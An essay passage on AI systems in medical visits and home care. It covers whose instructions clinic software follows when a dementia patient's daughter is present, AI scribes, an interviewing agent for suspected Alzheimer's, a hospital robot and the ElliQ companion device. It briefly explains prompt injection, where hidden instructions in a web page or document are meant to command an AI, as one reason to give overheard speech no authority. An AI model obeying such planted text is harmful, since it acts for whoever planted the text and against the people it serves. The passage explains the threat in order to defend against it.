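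There is good reason to give most overheard speech no authority. OpenAI's category of content without authority is partly a defence against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for an AI in a web page or document. Similarly, a radio advertisement in the waiting room shouldn't be able to give the clinic's software orders. But software that sorts voices only into "user" and "everything else" gives Arthur no more authority than the radio.

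A better response to the daughter would depend on what she has the right to decide. She can tell the software not to discuss her own exhaustion, but she can't decide what medical advice her father gets. Her warning that he'll take the advice badly is still useful. The software could leave driving out of its spoken summary and tell the neurologist why, so that the neurologist can raise it with Arthur herself before he leaves. This would address the daughter's likely concern without letting her cancel the advice. Arthur still couldn't see the message about him, and whether the software may keep such things from him is a separate question.

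### For and against a fixed ranking

One argument for a fixed ranking is that the clinic can find out in advance what the software will do when the clinic's instructions conflict with a visitor's, and can check afterwards whether it did so. A ranking also makes manipulation harder, because a relative can't gain authority by sounding confident or claiming to be a nurse.

It also limits how much the software decides for itself. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, which it doesn't want models to pursue autonomously. They should follow the chain of command instead. The concern is reasonable in Arthur's case, because software that had heard one family for half an hour might decide that the daughter was controlling, or that Arthur was a danger on the road, and act on it. The October 2026 Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns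 against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

Authority in a consulting room depends on the question being decided. The neurologist knows more about dementia than Arthur does and should decide what to advise. Arthur should normally decide whether his daughter may hear the advice, and she knows best whether she can manage another year of caring for him. Any fixed ranking of the three will therefore be wrong for some questions. Yang and colleagues call the fixed hierarchy in their benchmark "not a recommendation". They argue that authority should come from an explicit policy based on ownership, delegation and consent, and that people should be able to contest the AI's decisions. They also argue that ranking by seniority risks reinforcing inequalities of power.

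OpenAI gives developers so much freedom because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users to lose out to competitors. This reasoning also applies poorly to Arthur, though it may hold for a shopping app. Arthur didn't choose the clinic's software and doesn't pay for it, so the supplier has to please the clinic, and he is unlikely to change neurologists because a machine ignored him.

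These objections count against using one ranking for every question that comes up in the room, but much less against a fixed rule about who sets the policy. The chain of command lets a developer write more detailed instructions, so the clinic could require the software to answer a patient's questions about his own care or refer them to the neurologist, whatever a relative has asked. It could also let anyone present tell the software to stop talking. Arthur would then have real authority over some things despite ranking below the clinic, but only because the clinic chose to give it to him. If the instruction to keep quiet about driving had come from the clinic, he would still need somebody outside the chain to complain to.

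## How does an AI scribe change a medical visit?

An ambient scribe only listens and writes, so it never has to choose whom to speak to. It can still change what the neurologist says to Arthur, what he is willing to tell her and how she describes him to other people. *Will an AI Scribe Improve Your Doctor Visit?*, a page for patients from the hospital system Dartmouth Health, cites a news report that more than a quarter of American medical practices already have an AI scribe.

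### From recording to signature

The doctor tells the patient about the scribe, presses a button on a phone or computer and begins the visit. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the next steps. A microphone converts the sound into numbers, and speech recognition turns the numbers into the most probable words. Diarization separates the speakers, who may get labels such as "clinician" and "patient". A language model then writes a note from this transcript, following instructions about headings and style. The model has only the transcript, with no access to the patient's face, walk or any long pause before an answer.

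*Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* describes a pilot at the University of Pennsylvania in which the AI scribe's draft was usually ready in less than a minute. The clinician then corrected and signed it.

| Stage | Whose instructions apply | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The clinician, who starts and stops it | Usually nobody |
| Transcript | The supplier, whose software produces it | The language model, and sometimes the clinician |
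| Draft note | The clinic, supplier and clinician, through a template | The clinician |
| Signed note | The clinician, who answers for it | Colleagues, insurers, perhaps lawyers, and the patient |

Arthur can refuse the recording or have it stopped, but otherwise he isn't a principal at any stage. Even the neurologist may have less control than she expects. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 45 people and 16 hours of clinic observations during a National Health Service (NHS) pilot in the English Midlands. A supplier reported that clinicians kept trying to change the prompts that determined what went into their letters, and that the health organisation stopped them because it hadn't approved the changes. What Arthur's letter covers may therefore depend on a template written by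 people who have never met him.

Doctors sometimes give an AI scribe instructions after the patient has left. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto in late 2024 and watched five of them at work. One doctor waited until a patient was out of the room, then typed an instruction to add that the patient had "very significant health anxiety".

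Clinicians are supposed to catch mistakes before they sign the note. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user accountable for the note and tells clinicians to check it every time. Kuhn cites a test with simulated visits in which 70 per cent of 44 drafts contained at least one error, and another test in which about three-quarters of the errors were omissions, which are hard to notice when the note reads smoothly.

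Checking the draft also depends on the doctor's memory, which the scribe may weaken. Five of the Toronto doctors said they remembered patients less well when they hadn't written the notes themselves. One described finding a statement in a draft and not knowing whether the patient had said it or the software had made it up. At the end of a long clinic, a doctor may sign a note just because it looks plausible.

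### Saying the examination aloud

An AI scribe gives doctors a reason to say aloud what they hear in a patient's chest, instead of listening in silence and typing the result. Dina Capalongo, an internist at Penn, told Gulf Today that her patients hear her say "Heart is regular" and learn why she is touching the inside of their leg. Randa Perkins, a doctor at Dartmouth Health, tells her patients that she isn't hearing "any murmurs or rubs", which are abnormal heart sounds.

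Ten of the 17 doctors in Toronto thought that talking this way helped patients understand the visit. One said it was better than wiggling somebody's knee and saying "huh". Another had begun to explain the reasons for recommendations. Some ended visits with a spoken summary, which was mainly for the scribe but also useful to the patient.

"Heart is regular" is an odd thing to say to a patient, because it leaves out "your" and sounds like a line from the note. The patient can probably work out that a regular heart is good news, but may not know whether having no rubs is good or bad.

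The awkwardness grows when the note must list what the doctor did not find. One Toronto doctor disliked announcing "I don't see this. I don't see that", because these details were for the note and didn't matter to the patient. A GP in the English pilot described speaking "as if there was a ghost in the room" and becoming robotic. An observer in a hospital clinic noted that a clinician sometimes spoke rather mechanically to both the scribe and the patient. Other clinicians in the pilot thought explaining their reasoning aloud was good practice.

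Patients have to adapt as well. When a patient says "I have a lot of pain over here", the microphone doesn't record where the pain is. A Toronto doctor asks patients to name the spot. Another doctor names it aloud ("right there on your medial left knee") and suspects that patients find this a little crazy. Huang and colleagues expect speech recognition to improve but think gestures will remain a problem as long as scribes rely on sound alone.

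Doctors still don't say some findings aloud. One doctor told a woman that she had a lump that needed further investigation, and later wrote, "Large, non-mobile, fixed-to-chest mass is concerning." The doctor said, "I would never say that to her." There may be good reasons to wait for test results before frightening someone, but if the woman opens her record, she will read the more alarming version with nobody there to explain it. Doctors kept such thoughts for the written note long before scribes existed, but a patient who has heard the rest of the examination described aloud may reasonably assume she has heard everything.

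The evidence that narration improves understanding is thin. Huang and colleagues interviewed no patients and relied on doctors' own impressions. In the Swiss ward-round trial, hearing the whole case discussed left patients more confused, but those doctors were talking to one another. A doctor alone with a patient and a scribe can choose words that suit the patient. Several doctors in Toronto did this, speaking more slowly and in more detail than the note required and saving technical terms for the written version.

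Some scribes can translate everyday language into clinical terms, so doctors have much less reason to speak that way themselves. The neurologist can say, "Your heart sounds regular, Arthur, and I can't hear anything unusual", and still get a usable line in the note. Arthur probably benefits from narration worded like that, but much less from hearing her recite "Gait unsteady" for the record while he puts his shoes back on.

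### Attention and eye contact

Doctors who don't have to type can look at the patient more. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026) reports on 169 consultations with nine experienced specialists in Singapore. With a scribe, eye contact rose from 69.6 to 77.1 per cent of the consultation, while consultation length didn't change significantly. Surveyors also questioned 39 of 45 eligible patients straight after visits with a scribe. Twenty-seven said the doctor had focused on them more, and none reported discomfort.

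The specialists chose which sessions to use the scribe in, and the observers knew when it was on. The hospital had developed the software itself. Doctors could exclude patients they considered unsuitable for the survey, such as someone who had just received a poor prognosis. That was reasonable, but it may have excluded some of the patients who most disliked being recorded.

A much larger survey at Stanford had similar results. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 2,202 patients after visits with a scribe. About 70 per cent found it helpful and 74 per cent wanted the doctor to use it again, while 19 per cent did not. Sixty per cent were 70 or older, so the support didn't come mainly from the young. However, the response rate is unknown, and patients who refused the scribe couldn't take part. The survey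 also left out questions about privacy, trust and communication with the doctor.

Routine satisfaction scores suggest a fairly narrow benefit. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026) reports that in emergency departments, 82.0 per cent of visits with AI received the highest score for listening, compared with 76.6 per cent of visits without it. But patients were not significantly more likely to recommend the department. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) found no change in patient satisfaction at a medical group, and only a non-significant rise in the score for "provider listened to me" among doctors who used the scribe a lot.

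In an Australian outpatient trial (*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*), 68 per cent of surveyed patients said the clinician had spent more time speaking directly with them than at previous visits. This is weak evidence because it relies on patients' memories of earlier visits, but it fits with the Singapore measurements. A neurologist who looks up from her keyboard can give Arthur more chances to speak, if she looks at him rather than at his daughter.

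### What patients hold back

Surveys taken before a scribe is introduced show more reluctance. For *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* (2025), Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues contacted 9,171 patients of an academic medical centre in California, and about 20 per cent (1,893) responded. According to Kuhn's summary, 48 per cent of respondents expected to feel favourable about a scribe, 33 per cent were neutral and 19 per cent were unfavourable.

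For *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (2026), Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller surveyed 55 people in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. Of the 54 who answered the relevant questions, 30 per cent said they would be less open about their concerns if AI were listening, and 44 per cent disagreed. A third expected the consultation to feel less personal. Eight of the 21 respondents aged 60 or over preferred that the clinic not use AI at all, compared with none of the 15 aged 45 to 59. The paper does not give a response rate, and people in a fracture clinic may have less to hide than people in a memory clinic.

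Doctors have seen some of this reluctance in practice. Seven of the 17 in Toronto described patients who seemed to reconsider what they would disclose. One man didn't want a sensitive problem recorded even after his doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the man didn't want "somebody else to formulate an opinion or note on him". If so, stronger data security wouldn't have helped, because he objected to someone else describing him. At Dartmouth Health, one of Perkins's patients asked her to stop the recording, told her something very private and then asked her to restart it.

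Other patients may keep quiet. In *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, Gerke and Simon (2025) discuss an invented patient who wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing new symptoms. The patient has refused the recording in advance but gives in when the doctor says, "I rely on this technology". The patient then raises no further questions, and the doctor would probably consider the visit a success.

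This is why clinicians' reassurances are hard to rely on. In *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health* (2026), a clinician who had worried that patients with eating disorders would hold back reported that the scribe hadn't been a barrier. That may be true, but a clinician can't easily notice what a patient has decided not to mention. A better test would compare what similar patients disclose in visits with and without a scribe. Arthur, for example, might admit to the neurologist that he got lost, but not if he thinks a recording could lead to him losing his driving licence.

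### Whose account enters the note?

When a companion joins the visit, the scribe can draw on what they say, but it may also confuse them with the patient. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Some had seen drafts that attributed someone else's symptoms to the patient, or recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. In one visit, a nurse came in to discuss another patient's chemotherapy order, and the scribe included that in the draft too.

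Some of these errors begin when the software assigns words to the wrong voice, a failure of diarization. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six scribes in simulated visits and rated four good and two poor at handling multiple speakers. Interpreters can also introduce errors, and in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), scribes carried these into the notes of simulated visits.

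Even when speakers are labeled correctly, the language model can attach a fact to the wrong person. A man in Toronto mentioned that his wife's leg also hurt, and her leg pain ended up in his note. Kuhn warns that the model can record a relative's illness as the patient's own, or a doctor's question as something the patient reported.

The draft may also omit who made a claim. Doctors call a companion who describes the patient's symptoms an informant, and memory clinics depend on informants. When Arthur and his daughter disagree about whether he left the gas on, "Left gas on last week" presents her account as fact. "Daughter reports that he left the gas on last week; he disputes this" records the disagreement, which a later reader needs to know about when deciding whether Arthur can live alone.

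Corrections can be lost for a similar reason. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues that a draft might keep an early version of a patient's story unless somebody clearly restated the later one. The man in Rome whose wife whispered a correction about his glaucoma could end up with a note saying he had no other illnesses. Drafts can also turn a doctor's "possibly" into a firm diagnosis, so a neurologist who wonders aloud about early dementia needs to check that the note keeps the doubt.

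Companions also reveal things about themselves and about people who aren't there. In *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation*, Chim, Pearson and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant personal details about patients' relatives, friends and colleagues to transcripts of ten consultations, making 420 versions, and had six language models write notes from these. Without a privacy instruction, between 7 and 36 per cent of the notes included such details, depending on the model and the format. An instruction to include only information relevant to the patient's care reduced the range to 2 to 33 per cent.

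Editing the finished note in a separate step worked better. When the researchers asked the models to keep only what was relevant to the patient's care, 2 to 6 per cent of notes still contained the details. When they asked the models to "preserve privacy", 12 to 33 per cent did. One note named Lisa from accounting and described her worries about her mental health, but also included a statement that these details had been left out. The models date from late 2024, so current ones may do better, but the difference between the two instructions still shows that a clinic has to define what it wants to keep out.

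Even with the better instruction, it is hard to decide whether Arthur's record should mention his daughter's exhaustion. It is relevant to his care because she provides much of it, but it is also private. NHS England tells clinicians to consider whether information about another person belongs in the record, as they would when taking notes by hand, and to remove it if they judge that it doesn't. This gives her and her absent mother some protection, if the neurologist has time to follow the guidance.

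The advice on third parties does less for Arthur, because nearly everything his daughter says about him will seem relevant to his care, and the advice doesn't mention recording who said what. NHS England separately requires clinicians to correct inaccuracies, but "left gas on last week" may be accurate and still omit that Arthur disputes it.

Kuhn advises clinicians to take extra care when a visit involves several family members or a patient with cognitive impairment, and to identify speakers aloud when necessary. The neurologist could do this by saying, "Arthur, your daughter remembers the gas being on, and you don't think it was. Is that right?" The recording then includes both accounts, and Arthur has a chance to correct the neurologist's summary before it becomes a note.

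### A note about "the patient" or a letter to "you"

AI scribes imitate the style of notes written for professionals. One clinician told Guo and colleagues that notes are "mainly for clinicians", even though patients can read them. Another complained that the draft said "black stool" when it should have said "patient denies melena", using the medical term for black stool. The correction makes the note look more professional but replaces words that the patient heard and understood. "Denies" is routine in medical notes, but to a patient it can sound as if the doctor didn't believe them.

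Other readers influence the wording too. A neurosurgeon makes sure notes mention the weeks of physical therapy an insurer requires before approving an operation. A doctor who thinks a patient doesn't have lupus writes "low suspicion for lupus", partly as legal protection. The patient may take that as a reason to worry.

Here is how the same part of Arthur's visit might look in two documents:

| Note about the patient | Letter to the patient |
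|---|---|
| "Denies getting lost." | "You told me that you haven't been getting lost." |
| "Daughter reports police brought him home in March." | "Your daughter told me that the police brought you home one evening in March. You don't remember this." |
| "Advised to cease driving." | "I advised you to stop driving, and we talked about how you could get to the bowls club." |

The note is quicker for a family doctor to read. The letter treats Arthur as the person who needs the information, and makes it harder to include anything about him that the neurologist wouldn't say to his face. In 2018, Britain's Academy of Medical Royal Colleges advised hospital doctors to write outpatient letters directly to patients, in plain language, with a copy to the family doctor. A list of diagnoses and medicines at the top of the letter can still give the family doctor the essentials.

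Patients can also benefit from reading ordinary notes. In the American OpenNotes project, which began in 2010, about 100 primary care doctors invited patients to read their visit notes online. At each of the three sites, at least three-quarters of the readers who answered a survey said this helped them feel more in control of their care, and fewer than one in ten said the notes had confused, worried or offended them. The doctors wrote those notes themselves, and the project didn't compare them with letters. The results support letting Arthur see what the clinic writes about him, but they can't show that "you" works better than "the patient".

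Writing for the patient can make the record less complete. *Pediatric oncology healthcare professionals' attitudes to and awareness of regulations* (2025) reports that some staff leave information out because families can read it online, which could put patients at risk. A letter to Arthur would make this problem worse. The neurologist might need to record that Arthur's daughter is close to giving up, but she may have said so on the understanding that her father wouldn't find out. This information may need to go in a separate note with restricted access.

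Scribes make it easy to produce separate documents for patients and clinicians. Some clinicians in the English pilot liked being able to get summaries for different levels of medical knowledge, and a Toronto doctor used a scribe to turn spoken advice about exercise and sunshine into a list for the patient. The sample explanation that NHS England gives clinicians mentions a letter to "you/another health and care organisation", which leaves them to choose the addressee. But each extra version has to be checked, and a mistake corrected in the note can remain in the letter.

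Patients could help check the notes. A participant in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) wanted to review a scribe's note before it went into the record. In the fracture clinic survey, 17 of the 55 respondents said being able to review notes would make them more comfortable. Gerke and Simon also want patients to have easy access to their notes and to know how to correct them, but warn against making patients feel responsible for catching errors.

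An online portal is a poor way to show Arthur his letter, because he may not remember the visit by the time he logs in. A draft can be ready within a minute, so the neurologist could read him the main points before he leaves. Arthur could then object to the part about the gas while everyone who discussed it is still in the room.

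## Whom should a care device speak to when a relative is present?

Unlike a scribe, a machine that asks questions has to address each one to someone. One simple rule is to always address the patient and let the relative join in. Researchers at Emory University in Atlanta gave roughly this rule to an AI interviewer for people with suspected dementia. Patients did a larger share of the talking with the AI than with a specialist, but some relatives kept quiet about things the doctors needed to know.

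### An interviewer that speaks to the patient

*Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent designed to take a patient's history before the appointment, because specialists have little time to do it. The agent spoke through a laptop and covered about 30 topics, such as memory, movement and changes in personality. Its instructions were to play an expert neurologist and "always speak directly to the patient". It could accept answers from either the patient or the informant, and if the informant was silent, it had to invite them to contribute too.

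These instructions are hard to reconcile. An agent that asks Arthur's daughter what she has noticed is no longer speaking to Arthur. It could instead tell him, "Your daughter is welcome to add anything", which invites her to speak while still addressing him. The researchers also describe the agent as speaking to the patient first and inviting the informant when needed, so it may have been less strict in practice than its instructions.

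The team interviewed 35 people at a clinic for cognitive disorders. The first five gave mostly short answers to yes-or-no questions, so the team rewrote the questions and left those five out of the analysis. The other 30 were aged 47 to 89. Eighteen, including everyone who couldn't live fully independently, brought an informant, usually a spouse or adult child. Patient and informant sat side by side with two microphones. The agent waited through up to five seconds of silence before speaking, or up to ten if the question called for a long answer.

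Half the participants had an agent that received the whole script at once, and half had one that received one topic at a time. The researchers compared both agents with 25 interviews in which specialists questioned the same patients, either that day or up to three months later. The table gives averages.

| Interviewer | Patient's turns | Informant's turns | Words per patient turn | Words per informant turn |
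|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 81.6 | 51.6 | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| Agent, whole script | 47.4 | 17.0 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Agent, one topic at a time | 57.5 | 19.9 | 39.5 | 45.3 |

Patients took about one and a half turns for every informant turn with a specialist and nearly three with the agent, where everybody also spoke for longer at a time. Multiplying the average number of turns by their average length gives a rough estimate of 1,000 words each from patients and informants with a specialist, compared with 1,500 to 2,300 from patients and 600 to 900 from informants with the agent. The patients' averages appear to include people who came alone, so the balance within each pair may have been more even.

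Two reviewers checked every transcript for 32 symptoms to find out what the agent had missed. Where the agent's and the specialist's interviews disagreed, the reviewers read both and decided whether the patient had the symptom. The agent's interviews brought out 83.5 per cent of the symptoms that were present (sensitivity), and none of the symptoms the reviewers judged absent appeared as present (100 per cent specificity). These figures are for symptoms such as falls or hallucinations, not for diagnoses, and they leave out symptoms that remained unclear. They probably overstate the agent's accuracy, because the reviewers used its transcripts as part of the evidence for their final decisions.

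The agent was more thorough than the specialists. A typical important symptom went unmentioned in 13 per cent of the agent's interviews, compared with 30 per cent of the specialists'. But the agent took a median of 46 minutes, compared with 25 for a specialist's history-taking, and 11 of its 30 interviews ended early. In seven of those, it had mistaken something in the conversation for a request to stop. The 19 participants who filled in a questionnaire mostly liked the agent, and one appreciated that it "gave us time to talk".

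### Why some relatives held back

Some informants went along with the patient's account although they seemed to disagree with it, or withheld a correction to avoid an argument. They often gave the specialist the conflicting information later. Several told the research team that they hadn't wanted to upset their loved one in an interview they knew no doctor would use, but felt they had to speak up with the specialist. Breithaupt and colleagues think this reluctance to disagree may have lowered the agent's sensitivity.

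The rule about whom to address may have contributed. The students who talked to the robot travel agent hardly ever spoke unless it looked at them, and a daughter who hears every question go to her father may wait in the same way. But both versions of the agent followed the same rule, so the study can't show what effect a different rule would have had. A specialist can also notice a daughter's expression and turn to her, which the agent could not do.

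Relatives were more willing to correct the patient in front of a specialist, even though the specialists also saw patients and informants together. The patient's presence makes correcting them painful, but it can't explain this difference by itself.

According to the informants, the difference was whether speaking up would do any good, and this explanation fits the results best. A daughter has little reason to hurt her father for a research transcript, but a good reason if his diagnosis depends on what she says. If the informants are right, relatives would become more candid once the clinic used the interviews, even if the agent still spoke to the patient with both of them in the room.

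The order of the interviews complicates this, because the agent always went first. Families had time to think about its questions, and perhaps to ask other relatives, before they saw the specialist. In a better experiment, researchers would tell every family that the specialist will read the transcript. They would then randomly assign each family to an agent that questions only the patient or one that also questions the relative, and interview some pairs together and others apart.

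### Interviewing them separately

Breithaupt and colleagues plan to have the agent phone the patient and the informant separately. Arthur's daughter could then describe the evening the police brought him home without contradicting him to his face. Phone calls would also reach people who can't easily travel to a specialist.

Arthur would lose the chance to hear what his daughter says in her phone call and reply to it. He may have an explanation for that evening, or remember that it was his brother the police brought home. In a joint interview he could at least object, as the man in Rome did when he shook his head at his wife's answer. He would also not have his daughter's help in his own call if he couldn't think of a street name or didn't understand a question.

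The researchers recognise part of this problem. They ask how to show clinicians that two accounts differ "without privileging one voice over another", and they want the agent's summaries to note disagreements. That would help the neurologist, but Arthur would still depend on her to tell him about them. She could raise the main disagreements with him at the appointment, after warning his daughter. The daughter might then hold back on the phone as well. A clinic can't promise her complete confidentiality and also promise Arthur a chance to answer everything she says, so it has to decide which matters he needs to hear about. His getting lost is probably one of them, since he may lose his car over it, but her exhaustion need not be.

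Sometimes a doctor needs a patient to answer without help. In *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot*, Saslow (2026) describes how Jan Worrell took her husband, Jack, to a specialist, who asked him to name the president. Jack looked at her for help, and she turned to face the wall, as the doctor had told her to. That was hard on both of them, but a hint from her would have spoiled the test of his memory. There is less reason to keep a relative from helping with answers in an interview about daily life, because it isn't that kind of test.

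### A hospital robot that answered every remark

The European research project SPRING tested a talking robot at the Broca hospital in Paris, where older people come for day-long assessments. Many have suspected dementia and bring a relative or friend. They spend much of the day waiting, so the robot was there to give directions, read out the café menu and distract them with jokes and quizzes. It is 1.65 metres tall, with a touchscreen on its chest and moving eyes.

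*Multi-party Multimodal Conversations Between Patients, Their Companions, and a Social Robot* (Addlesee, Cherakara and colleagues, 2024) explains that the original design failed because it was made for a conversation between the robot and one person, so the robot replied to everything it heard. A patient and his wife couldn't exchange a few words without the robot interrupting. In one recorded conversation, somebody asked, "What time is my appointment?" and the other person answered that it was at ten. A robot that took the question as addressed to it would have talked over that answer.

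The team recorded more conversations with a person secretly operating the robot, and used them to design a new system around a language model. Before replying, the model had to decide whether the speaker was talking to the robot or to the other person. It was right 53 per cent of the time from the words alone, and 85 per cent when the researchers also told it whether the speaker was looking at the robot. With that information, it recognised 91 per cent of the remarks addressed to the robot, up from 31 per cent, so it should also ignore people less often.

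In that test, human annotators had recorded where people were looking. A robot has to work this out from its cameras and will sometimes be wrong. The task was also easier than following a meeting, because the model only had to distinguish between the robot and one other person.

The new system also handled pauses differently. *Incremental multi-party conversational AI for people with dementia* reports that people with dementia pause mid-sentence more often and for longer than others. The SPRING robot responds to such a pause by asking for the missing words instead of treating it as the end of a turn. If a patient says "Name a song by..." and stops, the robot asks "By who?", and the patient only has to add "Queen". The Emory agent waited longer instead. Waiting is probably better for someone who can find the word if nobody interrupts, while a short question may help someone who has forgotten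 what they were saying.

Alameda-Pineda, Addlesee and colleagues (2024), in *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare*, tested the robot with 20 patients and companions in mid-2023, when it could barely handle more than one person, and tested an improved version with 43 over the following months. Average acceptability rose from 15.5 to 20.8 out of 30 and usability from 47.9 to 57.0 out of 100, both still well below the researchers' thresholds for a finished product, 25 and 72. The increase in acceptability was statistically significant for patients but not for companions, and the change in usability was not significant for either group.

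Addlesee and colleagues say that users and hospital staff reported a dramatic improvement. It is unclear how much of this came from better handling of companions, because the second group also had better speech recognition and a robot that could answer many more questions. Alameda-Pineda and colleagues write that they had not yet been able to use the robot's gaze detection in the hospital. Each conversation lasted only five to ten minutes. The study excluded people with severe cognitive impairment, and some who had agreed to take part refused when they saw the robot.

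Patients' opinions of such robots varied. One thought the robot could "lighten some tasks", while another accepted a robot that helps lift someone who has fallen but not one that carries out the consultation. Several worried about mistakes, and the system's designers had reason to worry too, because a language model could invent instructions. In one example, the robot directed hungry visitors to the café but also told them to fast before their appointment, an instruction it had made up. A companion can catch such a mistake, which is one reason for the robot to let her speak.

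Another recorded remark was "My husband needs the bathroom". The wife asked, but her husband needs the answer. The robot could look at him while giving directions, and she would still hear them.

### Who pays for a device at home, and who sets it up

Staff decide what a clinic's machines are for, but in a private home several people may share that decision. ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, looks like a small table lamp with a moving head and a screen beside it. It greets people, suggests exercises and reminds them to take their medicine. It costs $250 to start and at least $40 a month, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, but some public programmes, including New York's Office for the Aging, supply it free. Saslow reports that most users so far have received theirs from nonprofits and state health departments. Often, then, neither the older person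 nor a relative pays for it.

The company says most users can set up ElliQ themselves, but local firefighters did it for Jan Worrell, who was then living alone on the coast of Washington state. In *ElliQ is a surprisingly helpful companion robot for older adults*, journalist Sheena Vasani recounts setting one up for her mother, whom she cares for. Other people can also influence what the robot talks about. Clinicians, families and care teams can set its health goals with the user's consent, according to *ElliQ Expands into Proactive Care with New AI Health Agent*.

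A daughter who wants her mother to exercise can set a goal in ElliQ, and the robot then cheerfully asks her mother, "Shall we do some tai chi?" The mother is the addressee, but her daughter may be a principal. This is harmless if the mother knows about the arrangement, although it is unclear whether someone with a failing memory can consent to it. If she doesn't know, she may think the suggestion came from the robot rather than her daughter.

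Vasani's mother, who has Parkinson's disease, had for weeks resisted her daughter's efforts to get her to exercise. Within days of ElliQ's arrival she was doing tai chi on the couch, and Vasani, in the next room, could hear her laughing and chatting with it. Her mother may have found it easier to accept a suggestion from a robot than from her daughter, or she may just have liked a new gadget. The article covers about a week, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted. Intuition Robotics reports that people in its pilot programmes used the robot 41 times a day on average, and that over 90 per cent said they felt less lonely. But Berlinger (2026) notes in *Building a Companion* that no datasets yet follow older people's or carers' use of AI tools over time.

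### When a relative walks in

Ordinary voice assistants mostly wait for a command. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) reports on Google Home devices in older people's homes. The devices never started a conversation, so users had full control but often got little benefit. Users wanted a device that remembered earlier conversations, but the researchers worried about giving Google the users' personal data.

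ElliQ starts conversations itself. Dor Skuler, a co-founder of the company, told Saslow that ElliQ calculates a score from 0 to 100 for how likely its owner is to respond. It speaks if the score is high, but may only move or light up if the score is a little lower. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old user whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone. But he likes that it remembers things about him, and he compares it to having somebody live with him.

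A person's readiness to talk is a poor guide to what visitors should hear. In Skuler's example of a good opening, ElliQ asks its owner about the stomach ache that kept her awake while she was worrying about her friend Sam. The question may comfort her when she is alone, but not when Sam is in the room. In Vasani's home, ElliQ showed reminders on its screen without reading them aloud, which was more discreet, but her mother could miss them if she wasn't looking.

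Suppose Arthur has such a device in his kitchen, and his daughter is visiting when his tablets are due. The device can remind him and inform her at the same time by saying, "Arthur, it's time for your tablets." Asking her "Has he had his tablets?" would make her responsible for something he may manage well himself. If he doesn't respond and missing the dose would be dangerous, the device should ask her for help, but it can first tell him, "Arthur, I'm going to ask your daughter to check," so that he knows why it is talking about him. Telling him first would also work after a fall, as long as it didn't delay the call for help.

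Vasani's home also had an Amazon Alexa device next to ElliQ. When her mother spoke to ElliQ, Alexa answered faster, and she told it to "shut up and let your sister talk". In a home with two devices, each needs to detect whether a person is addressing it, the other device or a relative.

### What relatives want to know

Relatives don't have to be in the room to receive information from a device. In January 2025 Intuition Robotics added an app for carers to its ElliQ companion robot. GamesBeat describes the app as a tool for managing and monitoring care remotely. Vasani reported at the time, in *The ElliQ companion robot can now send health updates to a caregiver*, that the robot could now share information about its user with someone else.

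Carers often have good reason to want a device to keep them informed. The carers in *An Accessible Multifunctional System to Support Safe and Independent Aging in Place* visited or called often but still worried constantly about the older person's safety, and many favoured continuous monitoring. The older people preferred to choose what to share, and one would "certainly like it to tell somebody" about a fall. Older people in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* were very concerned about who would receive the data and under what conditions. Part of their reluctance to share may come from a fear that others will use the data to question their independence.

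*Development and User-Centered Evaluation of Smart Systems for Loneliness Monitoring* quotes an older person who didn't want her daughter to know how she felt at every moment, and "certainly" didn't want her daughter to monitor her with an app. Another participant wanted others to know about a breakdown after three weeks alone, but not about an off day when she couldn't be bothered to go out for coffee. A participant who didn't want a daughter to see the data hesitated when the researchers asked whether they would want to see their own mother's.

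Adult children disagree among themselves too. Everyone interviewed for *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* was an adult child caring for a parent from far away. Some valued the reassurance that smart home data would give them. Others thought that a child who was neither a doctor nor near enough to help had little reason to see it. One imagined a parent objecting, "You are my child, not my doctor."

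Older people and their relatives could agree on emergency alerts. Older people in several of these studies would accept an alert about a fall or a crisis, and it would relieve some of their relatives' worry. Daily reports are harder to agree on, because on an ordinary day the relative gets reassurance while the older person gives up some privacy without needing help.

### A mother reads the report about her

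In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied daily reports of this kind. They first showed sample summaries of an older person's day to 12 relatives and two older adults. The relatives liked the summaries and preferred "your loved one" to "user", and most wanted more detail. The two older adults saw nothing they would want to hide, and one called herself "an open book". The researchers suspected that people couldn't judge the summaries properly until one about themselves went to their own family.

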